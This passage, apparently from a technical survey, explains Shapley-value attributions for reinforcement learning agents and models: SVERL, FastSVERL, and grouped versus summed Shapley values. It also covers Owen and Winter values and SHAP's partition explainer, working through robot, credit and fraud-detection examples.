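Missing information for one move does little harm here because the agent can correct its mistake on the next. For an agent that acts from camera images, exactly the same state rarely occurs twice, so local removal in practice lasts one step. If an engineer hides a pedestrian from the delivery robot for a tenth of a second, the log-odds of braking may fall by 6 while the expected return hardly changes, because the next image shows the pedestrian again. Hiding the pedestrian during the whole approach could cause a collision. To decide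 whether the robot can do without a sensor, the engineer needs to remove that sensor's input for the whole episode. Splitting inputs by phase of the task, as Kim and Park do for their robot arm, is a compromise.

Under global removal, the averaged policy relies on how often the fully informed agent visits each state, but removing inputs changes these frequencies. In the grid, the agent with inputs removed spends seven moves in state 1 instead of one. It may also reach combinations of visible features that the original agent never encounters, and the formula defines no action for them.

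Global scores still depend on the starting state, so Beechey and colleagues average them over the states the agent visits. For a grid with the same starting states and policy, they report averages of 1.43 for the column and 0.64 for the row. Applying their formula with the visiting frequencies above gives 0.86 and 0.36 instead. Exchanging the frequencies of states 1 and 2 reproduces the published figures. In both cases, the column's average is more than twice the row's.

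Beechey and colleagues prove that the same averaging always gives zero for behavior and prediction, so it is useless for both. The average of $\pi_S(a \mid x)$ over all visited states equals the overall frequency of action $a$, whatever $S$ is, so adding a feature to $S$ doesn't change it. For example, if the pedestrian readings make braking more likely when someone is near, they must make it less likely when nobody is.

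Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation but loses the direction of the effect. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports such averages for 16 features that a neural network extracts from Atari images. All the scores were negligible for one Ms. Pac-Man agent that took the same action throughout, because an input can change the probability of an action only if the policy sometimes acts differently.

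### Groups in place of features

The players in both SVERL papers are single features. The 2023 paper suggests that the grouped Shapley values of Jullum and colleagues could be applied to the framework, but it does not do this. The step is a direct extension. For a set $T$ of groups, define

$$v_{\text{group}}(T) = v\Bigl(\bigcup_{g \in T} g\Bigr),$$

where $v$ is any of the three value functions. The averaged policy accepts any set of features, including one made up of whole groups. The Shapley formula then runs over the groups, and its four properties still hold because they hold for every value function. The proof that behavior and prediction scores average to zero also carries over.

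To compute a local outcome score for the delivery robot's Pedestrian group, we would withhold position and speed together whenever the robot is in the current state. For a global score, we would withhold both for the whole trip.

### Making the explanations affordable

Beechey and Şimşek replace the exact calculation with learned models. Their method, FastSVERL, handles behavior in two stages:

1. A network receives a state in which a special value replaces the hidden features, and learns to predict the full policy's action probabilities. It cannot distinguish states that differ only in hidden features, so its best answer is their average, which is $\pi_S$.
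2. Another network learns scores $\phi_i$ that make $\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$ as close as possible to $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$ over many sets $S$. With the right weights on the sets, the exact solution is the Shapley values. A final correction spreads any remaining difference equally over the features so that the scores have the correct total.

Predictions work the same way. Explaining outcomes would require calculating expected return separately for every combination of state and feature set, so FastSVERL instead trains one network that takes the state to be explained and the visible features as additional inputs.

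The method was accurate where it could be checked against exact answers. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the networks for behavior and outcome had mean squared errors below 0.01. That threshold is not very strict for behavior, since a squared error of 0.01 means a probability is off by 0.1, and the scores in the road-sign example were only 0.25. Errors also accumulated because the network that predicts Shapley values learns from the outputs of another imperfect network.

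Beechey and Şimşek then tried versions of Mastermind with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which had at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states. Explaining behavior took about 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates for the first network and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the second, with no clear increase as the game grew. The paper doesn't report computing times. Nobody can compute the exact scores at this size, so the low training losses show only that the second network agrees with the first. For outcomes, the final loss rose from 0.16 in the smallest of these games to 0.76 in the largest, and there is no proof that the network for expected return converges.

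A variant for explaining behavior skips the first network and uses the action probability in one randomly drawn matching state as a noisy substitute for $\pi_S$. In the small game, this halved the training time and was as accurate as training on exact values. However, it requires a way to draw matching states.

In a separate test on grids of different sizes, the computation needed for training grew with the number of states but hardly with the number of features. Grouping features would therefore save little computation here, though it would still help readers. The largest Mastermind board has six guesses, each with four letters and two clues, so scoring every feature separately produces 36 scores, and a player would rather know which guess mattered.

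### Explaining a chosen behavior

Return may be the wrong quantity when an engineer is worried about a specific habit, such as driving too close to the car ahead. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose to explain a behavior measure, which is any function $m$ that assigns a number to a policy. Their measure of tailgating is

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\bigl[1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\bigr],$$

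where $D$ is a collection of observations with another vehicle close ahead. To attribute tailgating to inputs, they would replace the return in SVERL with this measure. In the global version, this gives $v(S) = m(\pi_S)$. Once the averaged policy is available, evaluating $m$ requires no further driving.

For a measure of this form, linearity makes a group's tailgating score the negative of its average behavior score for the action "slower" over $D$. This average need not be zero, because $D$ contains only close-following situations, not everything the agent encounters. A measure can also compare two actions, such as the probability of overtaking minus the probability of staying in the lane, which avoids the problem of not knowing which action gained the probability that another lost.

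Rachum and colleagues built a driving simulator but have not implemented the attribution. During training, they used the simulator to track a collision measure based on six hand-picked observations in which the agent's action led to a crash. The simulator would suit group scores well because its observation is a table of 25 numbers with one row for each of five vehicles, and each vehicle forms a natural group.

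The scores would depend heavily on the choice of observations. Rachum and colleagues describe, for example, a measure of overtaking that records whether the agent changes lanes 20 meters behind another car. An agent that overtakes just as often but waits until it is 10 meters behind would get a low value, and the Shapley values would divide up a number that does not reflect how often it overtakes.

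## Grouped Shapley values and the alternative of summing

Leaving out one group at a time gave the robot's Pedestrian, Vehicle and Ground groups 6 points each, although the three had only 6 points to share. Shapley values avoid this overcounting. Their formula needs only a list of players and a value for every set of players, so the players can be groups. Jullum and colleagues call this method groupShapley. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be a partition with $G$ groups. The grouped Shapley value of a group $g$ is

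$$\phi^{\text{group}}_g = \sum_{R \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus \{g\}} \frac{|R|!\,(G-|R|-1)!}{G!}\,\bigl[v(R \cup \{g\}) - v(R)\bigr],$$

where $R$ is a set of groups, $|R|$ is the number of groups in it, and $v(R)$ is the output when all the features of those groups are available.

Scoring $G$ groups instead of $M$ single features shortens the sum by a factor of $2^{M-G}$, which is more than $10^{13}$ for 50 features in five groups. The computation still doubles with each additional group. In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas explain a model that predicts inflammatory bowel disease from gene activity. They keep only the predefined gene sets the model uses, which leaves 4,834 genes in 23 groups. Those groups have more than 8 million combinations, so they sample 5,000 of them and accept some error.

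One can also compute the Shapley value of every single feature and add up the values of a group's members. This is the summed Shapley value:

$$\phi^{\text{sum}}_g = \sum_{i \in g} \phi_i.$$

Both kinds of score add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ over all groups, so you can't tell from the total which kind an engineer has used. But the two scores for a single group can differ a lot. For example, the robot's Pedestrian group gets 2 from grouping and 3 from summing.

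### Why the scores differ

Jullum and colleagues prove that grouped and summed scores agree if the groups are statistically independent and the model is additive across them, meaning that it is a sum $f(x) = \sum_g f_g(x_g)$ in which each term uses the features of only one group. Both scores then equal $f_g(x_g) - \mathbb{E}[f_g(X_g)]$, the amount by which the group's term exceeds its average. Jullum and colleagues add that real applications rarely meet these conditions, but that the scores may agree without them.

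To find out exactly when they agree, it helps to break the value function into pieces:

$$v(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; T \neq \emptyset} \Delta(T).$$

The piece $\Delta(T)$ is what the features in $T$ add once all of them are available, beyond what smaller subsets of $T$ add. Game theorists call it a Harsanyi dividend. If $T$ has two or more features, $\Delta(T)$ is an interaction. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) gives the general formula, $\Delta(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|} v(S)$. The three pieces of the robot's value function are 6 for $\{p,s,o,w\}$, 2 for the clock and −2 for the brightness.

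As with the robot's three terms, we can score each piece separately. The features in $T$ are interchangeable, so each of them gets $\Delta(T)/|T|$, as Sarpong and Commey point out, and all other features get nothing. Summing over the members of $g$ then gives the group the share

$$\frac{|T \cap g|}{|T|}.$$

When the players are groups, the piece appears as soon as every group with a member in $T$ is available. Let $k(T)$ be the number of those groups. They too are interchangeable, however many features each contributes, so each gets the share

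$$\frac{1}{k(T)}.$$

Summing therefore divides an interaction by counting features, and grouping divides it by counting groups. The total difference for a group is

$$\phi^{\text{group}}_g - \phi^{\text{sum}}_g = \sum_{T:\, T \cap g \neq \emptyset} \Delta(T)\left[\frac{1}{k(T)} - \frac{|T \cap g|}{|T|}\right].$$

The bracket is zero if $T$ lies inside one group, or if $T$ contains the same number of features from each group it overlaps. An interaction between two features always satisfies one of these conditions, so it never causes a difference between grouping and summing. The smallest interaction that can cause one has three features, two in one group and one in another. Grouping splits this interaction equally between the two groups, while summing gives two thirds of it to the group with two features.

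The theorem of Jullum and colleagues is a special case. If the model is additive across groups and the groups are independent, no piece extends over more than one group, so both rules assign each piece entirely to its own group. Independence matters because Jullum and colleagues use conditional removal, which lets one group's features carry information about another's. Under marginal removal, the two rules agree even without independence if the model is additive across groups or if, for any partition, no interaction involves more than two features.

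In the robot example, the interaction of 6 points has two features in Pedestrian and one each in Vehicle and Ground:

| Partition and score | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Ground | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default partition, summed | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Default partition, grouped | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Vehicle and Ground merged, grouped | 3 | 3 for both together | | 0 |
| Position and speed separated, grouped | 1.5 for each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

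Merging Vehicle with Ground raises the grouped score of Pedestrian from 2 to 3, even though neither the policy nor the pedestrian has changed. The score rises because the interaction now involves two groups instead of three, so each group gets half of it.

Jullum and colleagues suggest that someone interested in a few specific features can leave these ungrouped and group the rest. But in the last row of the robot example, separating the pedestrian's speed from its position lowers the scores of Vehicle and Ground from 2 to 1.5. So splitting one group to examine it more closely may change the scores of groups that stayed the same.

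### Correlation as a source of interactions

Even a model that only adds up its inputs can have interactions in its value function under conditional removal. An example is $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, where the features are standard normal and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The input to explain is $(1,1,1)$, and the groups are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$.

One visible feature makes the expected value of each hidden feature $\rho$, so $v = 1 + 2\rho$. Two visible features make the expected value of the third $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, so $v = 2 + 2\rho/(1+\rho)$. This is less than twice the effect of one feature, because the second partly repeats what the first has already revealed. By symmetry, each feature has a Shapley value of 1, so summing gives the groups 2 and 1. Grouping gives the pair

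$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) + v(N) - v(\{3\})\bigr] = 2 - \frac{\rho^2}{1+\rho}.$$

The difference between the grouped and summed scores is one sixth of the three-way interaction, which is $6\rho^2/(1+\rho)$, as the share formula predicts. The difference is below 0.01 for a correlation of 0.1, about 0.07 for 0.3 and 0.43 for 0.9. As $\rho$ approaches 1, each feature nearly determines the other two, and the grouped scores approach 1.5 each. The features are then effectively three copies of one signal, and grouping divides the credit equally between the groups, while summing divides it equally among the copies.

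### The simulation of Jullum and colleagues

Jullum and colleagues measured the gap between grouped and summed scores in a simulation with 10 normally distributed features. Every pair of features had the same correlation, which they set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. One partition had groups of four, four and two features, and the other had five groups of two. For each model, they explained 100 observations and averaged the absolute difference between the two kinds of score.

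They used linear models and additive models built from cosines. Each type had one version without interactions, one with interactions inside groups and one with interactions between groups. All the interactions were between two features. They scaled every model's output to a standard deviation of 1 to make the gaps comparable.

Most of the results fit the share formula. In the linear models, interactions between groups did not widen the gap, as expected for two-way interactions, but stronger correlation did. In another experiment, Jullum and colleagues fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. The gap stayed small as long as the correlation between groups was weak.

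The gap was also larger for the partition with three groups. Jullum and colleagues suggest that a group's summed score varies more when the group has more features. Based on the share formula, the unequal group sizes may be another cause. If all 10 features are near-copies of one signal, summing gives the three groups about 40, 40 and 20 percent of the output, while grouped Shapley values give each a third. With five groups of two, both methods give each group 20 percent.

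One result does not fit. The cosine model with interactions between groups had a large gap even when the features were independent, and correlation hardly increased it. Its interactions have the form

$$h(a,b) = ab + ab^2 + a^2b.$$

The function $h$ is nonlinear but involves only two features. With independent features, it contributes one piece for $a$ alone, one for $b$ alone and one for the pair. In both partitions, every such pair has its two features in different groups, so the grouped Shapley values should exactly equal the sums of the individual ones. The model's non-additivity across groups, which Jullum and colleagues suggest as the explanation, therefore cannot account for the gap.

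Sampling error may be responsible. Jullum and colleagues estimated each expected output from 1,000 random draws, which gives a typical error of about 0.03 when no feature is visible. The error can be larger when a visible feature has an extreme value, because $h$ multiplies that value by the hidden ones. They already cite sampling error to explain why the measured gap is not exactly zero when their two conditions hold. But the same procedure produced no comparable gap for the linear model with interactions between groups, so the cosine terms would have to make the error much worse. Alternatively, the code may have computed a different function from the one printed. Repeating the experiment with 100,000 draws would help to distinguish these explanations, since sampling error would shrink tenfold and a real difference would remain.

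### The case for summing

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summed scores, because these are not proper Shapley values and take longer to compute. The first objection depends on whether the players are groups or features. A summed score adds up Shapley values from the game between features, which does not give the Shapley value of a game between groups. Someone who thinks the features are the real players will not find the sum improper.

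The computation required is a real disadvantage of summing, although it isn't necessary to compute a separate score for every feature. One can draw random orders of the features, add up the contributions of the group's members in each order, and average the totals. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method that estimates the sum directly. Its accuracy guarantee assumes that a single player has little influence once many others are present. That is often reasonable for training examples but less so for an agent's inputs, since one missing fact in the robot example removes the whole reason for braking.

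Lee and colleagues do not study inputs. Their players are training examples, their groups are datasets from different contributors, and the value of a set is the performance of a model trained on it. They want to pay contributors fairly, and they require five things of a payment rule:

- The payments add up to the value of all the data.
- If the value is a weighted sum of two other values, so are the payments.
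- A group gets nothing if none of its subsets ever adds anything.
- Two groups of equal size get the same payment if their members correspond one to one and contribute equally.
- A group's payment does not depend on how the remaining data are divided into groups.

Lee and colleagues call the last requirement faithfulness, meaning consistency between partitions, not agreement with a model. They prove that summing is the only rule that satisfies all five requirements. If every example is its own group, the first four requirements are essentially Shapley's, so each example gets its Shapley value. If some examples are then merged into a group $g$, the others must keep their values, so $g$ gets the rest of the total, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values. Regrouping the others cannot change this amount either.

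The argument does not require the players to be training examples, so the theorem also holds for the features of an observation. It does not settle the dispute, because grouping satisfies a different symmetry requirement. In the robot example, Pedestrian and Vehicle are interchangeable as wholes, meaning that adding either one to any set of other groups has the same effect, so grouping gives them equal scores. Summing gives Pedestrian twice Vehicle's score. The fourth requirement of Lee and colleagues does not apply to this pair, because Pedestrian has two features and Vehicle has one. Requiring equal scores for groups that are interchangeable as wholes means giving up the requirement that scores ignore how the other groups are divided.

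Miroshnikov and colleagues take the opposite view of the same property. A later version of their paper, *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021), calls summed scores "trivial group explainers" because they don't use the partition.

### What splitting a group does

Lee and colleagues worry that contributors could exploit grouped scores by dividing their data among several companies. They prove that splitting a group in two raises its expected total payment under two conditions. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution. Also, if $d_s$ is the average gain in performance from adding one example to $s$ others, the gains must satisfy

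$$d_s - 2\,d_{s+1} + d_{s+2} > 0.$$

A learning curve meets this condition if each example adds half as much as the previous one. If the next three examples add 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the expression equals 1/4.

The left side is also the interaction that three interchangeable examples would have when added to $s$ others, which connects the result to the share formula. If an interaction involves both halves of a group and $k-1$ other groups, splitting the group changes its combined share of it from $1/k$ to $2/(k+1)$. The group gains from the split if the interaction is positive and there is at least one other group.

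Lee and colleagues demonstrated the effect with an image generator they trained on 30 logos from each of four brands. Splitting Google's images into sets of 20 and 10, and Sprite's likewise, increased both brands' shares of the royalties under the grouped rule. For images generated from a request for a Vodafone logo, Google and Sprite each received more than Vodafone. Summed shares barely changed. Each estimate took almost 30 hours, so the published comparison comes from a single experiment.

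The inequality does not carry over to the inputs of an agent. A pedestrian's speed and the wetness of the ground are not draws from one distribution, and a policy has no learning curve over its inputs. Splitting a group can also lower its score. In the parliament with 49, 49 and 2 seats, parties B and C get 1/3 each when they act separately. As one bloc they have 51 seats and get all the credit, so splitting the bloc lowers their combined share from 1 to 2/3. In this game, the expression in the inequality equals −2.

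The experiment closest to ordinary explanation uses a diabetes dataset of 442 people. Lee and colleagues trained a linear model on 350 of them to predict how the disease would progress over a year, and measured its error on the other 92. They divided people by sex, by three age bands, by three bands of body mass index, and by every combination of these, which gave seven partitions of 2 to 18 groups each. To compare age bands across partitions, they added the scores of all groups within each band.

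Under grouped scores, the young, the middle-aged and the old each ranked first in at least one partition, even though only four of the seven partitions divide people by age. Under summed scores, the young always ranked first. By definition, an exact summed score cannot depend on the partition, so this result shows only that estimation error did not change the ranking. The grouped result is more informative because it shows that the choice of partition can change a conclusion on real data.

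Similarly, an agent's Pedestrian group might not rank first if the camera, ground or vehicle inputs were divided differently. Readers can't tell this from a grouped score alone, so they need to know the whole partition, including the groups they aren't asking about.

### The case for grouping

Summed scores depend on how an engineer encodes the information inside a group. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) shows this for credit scoring. A lender can record a client's late payments as the number up to three months late and the number more than three months late, or as the total number and the number more than three months late. The summed scores can differ between the two encodings, even though either pair can be calculated from the other and an adjusted model makes the same predictions from both.

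In their example, a client has made 40 payments more than three months late and has no shorter delays. The model also uses yearly income, and it predicts a probability of default close to 1 as soon as any nonzero figure is available. In the first encoding, the count of shorter delays is zero, so it contributes nothing, and the long delays and income get 1/2 each. In the second encoding, all three figures are nonzero and each gets 1/3. The summed score for late payments rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because the encoding changed, while the grouped score is 1/2 in both cases.

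Chen, Chen and Ye prove that grouped scores never change when someone re-encodes a group's features reversibly. Grouping only uses the output with the whole group either available or absent, and re-encoding affects neither. This matters for agents because their designers choose between many equivalent encodings. For example, a velocity can be two components or a speed and a direction, and a single category, such as an object's type, can be several columns of zeros and ones.

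In an image, an object's number of raw features may reflect only its size. Suppose a policy adds 6 to the log-odds of braking only when all 200 pixels of a pedestrian and all 20 pixels of a stop sign are present. Summing the pixels' Shapley values gives the pedestrian about 5.5 and the sign about 0.5, although neither has any effect without the other. Treating each object as a single group gives them 3 each.

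Chen, Chen and Ye also object that a summed score can fall when a client's record gets worse. In one of their examples, late payments rise from 2 to 4 while the amount owed and a favorable credit score stay the same. The summed score for late payments and amount owed drops from 1.33 to 1.17, while the grouped score stays at about 1.00. They call the drop absurd, but it follows from how the model uses the credit score. When the amount owed is unavailable, the favorable credit score can offset 2 late payments but not 4, so its Shapley value changes from −0.33 to −0.17. The predicted probability is close to 1 in both cases, so the total for the other two features must fall. The drop is awkward for a lender who has to justify a decision to a client, but it is not a calculation error.

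If a rule gives ordinary Shapley values to features that form their own groups, its scores must depend on how a group is encoded or on how the other features are divided into groups. The client with 40 late payments shows this. When every feature is its own group, income gets 1/2 in the first encoding and 1/3 in the second. If the score for income doesn't depend on whether the two figures for late payments form one group or two, it is still 1/3 when they are grouped together. But if scores also didn't depend on encoding, income would have to get the same score in both encodings.

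The choice therefore depends on whether the division into groups or the division into features is more arbitrary. Grouping is better when the groups are well-defined things, such as the objects on a screen, and the raw features are pixels or columns that nobody cares about. Summing is better when people want to compare several partitions of the same features, because it keeps the scores consistent. A large gap between the two scores means that interactions of three or more features cross group borders. A partition that kept each of these interactions within one group would remove the gap. Owen values start from the grouped score and divide it among the group's members.

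### Scores that are neither grouped nor summed

Both rules can give two groups the same score even when removing one group would have a larger effect than removing the other. In an example from Kępczyński and Skibski, players A and B together produce one unit of a good, and players C and D together produce another. Each player has a Shapley value of 1/2, so the pairs $\{A,B\}$ and $\{A,C\}$ both have a summed score of 1. Treating either pair as a single player also gives 1. But removing A and B eliminates one unit, and removing A and C eliminates both.

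Kępczyński and Skibski propose a Union Shapley value that counts $\Delta(T)/|T|$ once for every $T$ that contains at least one member of the group. This gives 1/2 to $\{A,B\}$ and 1 to $\{A,C\}$. We get the same numbers if we remove the members one at a time and add up the Shapley value each has just before it is removed. After A is removed, B is worth nothing, but C is still worth 1/2. In the robot example, Pedestrian would get 1.5, the same as Vehicle and Ground, and the scores would add up to 4.5 instead of 6, so the Union Shapley value can't be used to divide the output among groups. Kępczyński and Skibski also identify, for each of the three rules, a set of axioms that only that rule satisfies, which suggests that we can't choose between the rules using axioms alone.

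Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, define another score. It counts only interactions that contain the whole group:

$$\varphi(g) = \sum_{T \supseteq g} \frac{|g|}{|T|}\, I(T).$$

Here $I(T)$ covers both AND interactions, which appear when all the features in $T$ are present, and OR interactions, which appear when at least one is. Zheng and colleagues prove that the summed score equals $\varphi(g)$ plus a remainder that comes entirely from interactions involving some but not all members of the group. They say this remainder is why scores for a group conflict with scores for its members.

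The theorem explains why $\varphi$ differs from the summed score, but not why the grouped score differs from it. The robot's interaction contains all of Pedestrian, so $\varphi$ and the summed score are both 3, while the grouped score is 2. An interaction between the pedestrian's position and the wetness of the ground would contain only part of Pedestrian and create a remainder, but the grouped and summed scores would still agree because the interaction involves only two features.

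The decomposition can test whether a model treats a group as a unit. Zheng and colleagues compute the share of a group's total interaction strength that comes from interactions containing the whole group. For the robot, this share is 1 for Pedestrian and 0 for Camera, because the clock and the brightness act separately. In networks trained to imitate functions with known interactions, the share averaged 0.95 for groups the functions always used as a whole and 0.01 for groups they never used that way. In a language model that classified film reviews, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.74. The words "rivaling blair", which split the film title *Blair Witch*, scored 0.43.

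Zheng and colleagues also applied their score to KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. KataGo chooses moves with a search guided by a value network, and they explained only the network's estimate of how likely White is to win. In SVERL's terms, this is a prediction score, which does not explain why KataGo chose a move.

KataGo played 40 moves against itself, and professional players then picked five white and five black stones to explain. The other stones stayed on the board as a fixed background. The chosen stones were taken off the board in every combination, and the log-odds were adjusted to compensate when one side had more stones left. Ten stones already give 1,024 positions to evaluate, so the analysis covered only part of the board.

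Professional players marked some of the groups as familiar shapes, and Zheng and colleagues took others from the sets of stones with the strongest interactions in the network. A group's score was positive if it helped White and negative if it helped Black. Zheng and colleagues suggest that experts can learn new shapes from the groups found through the network's interactions. A shape marked by a professional may not be one of these groups. Its $\varphi$ can then be close to zero even if its stones matter a great deal individually, because $\varphi$ leaves out every interaction that involves only some of them.

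## Owen values: dividing a group's credit among its members

The grouped score of the robot's Camera group is 0, which gives no hint that the clock makes braking more likely and the brightness makes it less likely. The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced a rule in 1977 that keeps the grouped scores and also scores each member. Like the Shapley value, the Owen value credits a feature with what it adds when it arrives, but it counts only the orders in which the members of each group arrive together:

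1. Put the groups in a random order.
2. Put the members of each group in a random order.
3. Add the features one at a time in the resulting order, and note how much each one changes the output.
4. Average these changes over all such orders.

The robot's six features can arrive in 720 orders, and 96 of these keep the default groups together.

For a feature $i$ in group $g$, let $R$ be a set of other groups, $Q_R$ all the features in those groups, and $K$ a set of other members of $g$. The Owen value of $i$ is

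$$\omega_i = \sum_{R \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus \{g\}} \; \sum_{K \subseteq g \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(G-|R|-1)!}{G!} \cdot \frac{|K|!\,(|g|-|K|-1)!}{|g|!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R \cup K \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup K)\bigr].$$

The first fraction is the probability that exactly the groups in $R$ arrive before $g$. The second is the probability that exactly the members in $K$ arrive before $i$.

In the robot example, the pedestrian's position $p$ raises the output by 6 only if $s$, $o$ and $w$ are already present. The Pedestrian group arrives after both Vehicle and Ground with probability 1/3, and $p$ arrives after $s$ with probability 1/2, so the Owen value of $p$ is 6 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1. By symmetry, $s$ also gets 1. The robot's own speed $o$ has no partner in its group, so it gets 6/3 = 2, and so does the wetness $w$. The clock and the brightness change the output by 2 and −2 whenever they arrive,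 so their Owen values are 2 and −2.

The Owen value can also be defined using the pieces $\Delta(T)$ that made grouped scores differ from summed scores. It splits each piece equally among the $k(T)$ groups that have a member in $T$, then splits each group's share equally among its members in $T$. Each such member of a group $g$ therefore gets a fraction $1/(k(T)\,|T \cap g|)$ of the piece, which for $p$ is $1/(3 \cdot 2)$.

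### Properties it keeps and loses

The members' Owen values add up to the grouped Shapley value of their group. To see why, fix an order of the groups and let $R$ be the groups that come before $g$. As the members of $g$ arrive one after another, the output moves from $v(Q_R)$ to $v(Q_R \cup g)$. Whatever order they arrive in, their contributions add up to the difference between those two outputs, which is the contribution of $g$ as a single player. Averaging over the orders of the groups gives

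$$\sum_{i \in g} \omega_i = \phi^{\text{group}}_g.$$

Owen values therefore depend on the partition, just as grouped scores do. Merging Vehicle with Ground, which raised Pedestrian's grouped score from 2 to 3, also raises the Owen values of $p$ and $s$ from 1 to 1.5 each.

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to rules of this kind, lists which properties of Shapley values Owen values keep. Owen values still add up to the whole change in output, give zero to a feature that never adds anything, and don't depend on how the features are named. They equal ordinary Shapley values if every feature forms its own group. But symmetry is guaranteed only within a group, so interchangeable features in different groups can get different scores. The robot's $p$ and $o$ are interchangeable in the value function, but $p$ gets 1 and $o$ gets 2 because $p$ shares its group's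 credit with $s$.

This makes it risky to rank features from different groups by their Owen values, because a feature can rank low just because its group has many members. Comparisons within a group are safer, but they can still be unstable if the group contains near-copies of one signal, since the split between the copies depends on which one the model happens to use.

The Banzhaf–Owen value replaces the two fractions in the formula with equal weights for all sets $R$ and for all sets $K$. Its scores don't always add up to the output. For the robot, they add up to 4.5 instead of 6.

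Another alternative, the two-step Shapley value, computes each member's Shapley value as if its group were alone, then splits the rest of the grouped score equally among the members. In the robot example, this gives the same scores as the Owen value. But if the policy used only the pedestrian's position and the wetness of the ground, the two-step rule would give half of Pedestrian's credit to the unused speed reading, while the Owen value would give all of it to the position.

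### An example from fraud detection

Naudot and colleagues illustrate Owen values with a fraud detector they built on synthetic data. The detector recognizes a stolen account by the transaction amount, an odd hour, a location mismatch, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. The last three all describe a suspicious login, so Naudot and colleagues put them in one group.

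To show what grouping changes, suppose the detector adds 6 to the log-odds of a stolen account if the hour is unusual and at least one of the three login signals is present. With ordinary Shapley values, the hour is credited with all 6 points except in the quarter of orders where it is added before all three login signals. The hour therefore gets 4.5 and each login signal gets 0.5. The hour appears to matter three times as much as the whole login, although neither has any effect without the other.

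With Owen values, the hour gets 3 and the login group gets 3, or 1 for each login signal. If the bank adds a fourth login signal that is interchangeable with the other three, the hour's Shapley value rises to 4.8, while its Owen value stays at 3. Owen values are more informative here because the hour's importance doesn't depend on the number of redundant login signals.

A plain grouped score would also give the login 3 points, but it would not divide them among the three signals. Naudot and colleagues recommend ordinary Shapley values for finding the individual signals a model is most sensitive to, Owen values when several signals belong to one source of evidence, and grouped scores when only the source as a whole matters.

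### Groups inside groups

Groups can belong to larger groups. Game theorists call the Owen value extended to these nested groups the Winter value, after Eyal Winter, who described it in 1989. SHAP, a widely used open-source package for Shapley values, calculates it with its partition explainer, which works down a tree of features.

The robot's default groups fit into such a tree:

- Surroundings $\{p, s, w\}$, which splits into Pedestrian $\{p, s\}$ and Ground $\{w\}$
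- Machine $\{o, c, b\}$, which splits into Vehicle $\{o\}$ and Camera $\{c, b\}$

Pedestrian and Camera then split into single features. To score $p$, start at the top with nothing available and follow the branches that contain $p$:

1. Surroundings arrives either before or after Machine. The features already present are either none or $\{o, c, b\}$, with weight 1/2 each.
2. Within Surroundings, Pedestrian arrives either before or after Ground. This gives four possible sets of features already present: none, $\{w\}$, $\{o, c, b\}$ and $\{o, c, b, w\}$, with weight 1/4 each.
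3. Within Pedestrian, $p$ arrives either before or after $s$. There are now eight sets, with weight 1/8 each.
4. The position $p$ adds 6 to the set $\{o, c, b, w, s\}$ and nothing to the other seven, so its score is 6/8 = 0.75.

In general, let $Q$ be the features already present, and let a group $T$ split into $T_1$, which contains $i$, and $T_2$. The recursion is

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2, T_1).$$

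At a group that does not split further, each member gets an equal share of $v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)$.

| Feature | Shapley value | Owen value, default partition | Nested tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian position $p$ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian speed $s$ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Own speed $o$ | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Ground wetness $w$ | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Camera clock $c$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Image brightness $b$ | −2 | −2 | −2 |

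The robot's own speed scores twice as much with the tree as with ordinary Shapley values. It is the only feature on the Machine side that takes part in the interaction, so it gets half of the 6 points. Each level of the tree can change the scores in this way.

Using a tree greatly reduces the number of evaluations. Each split of a group requires two new evaluations and leaves four smaller problems, because each half can arrive first or second. A balanced tree with eight features needs at most 44 evaluations, compared with 256 for ordinary Shapley values. The number of evaluations grows roughly with the square of the number of features, the rate SHAP's documentation gives for exact scores on a balanced tree.

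A 224-by-224-pixel image would still need more than a billion evaluations, so the partition explainer limits how many it runs. It splits the most promising groups first, and when it reaches the limit, it divides each unsplit group's credit equally among its members. SHAP's *Partition explainer*, a notebook in the package's documentation, recommends this approach for text and images, where a contiguous passage or region makes sense as a unit. For tables, it instead recommends a method that always divides the credit down to single features. The two methods agree when evaluations are unlimited.

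A limited budget can hide how a group's credit divides among its members, which Owen values are meant to show. If the explainer always splits the group with the largest total next, it splits Camera, whose total is 0, only after the groups with larger totals. If the budget runs out before then, the clock and the brightness each get 0.

### Where the tree comes from

For tables, an engineer can build the tree by clustering similar columns, as SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* does with housing data. For images, the groups are regions, which a segmentation method has to supply. SHAP's default method ignores the image's content. It halves the image along its longer side, then halves each piece the same way until it reaches single pixels. These cuts often run through an object, so separating the object from its background can take many splits.

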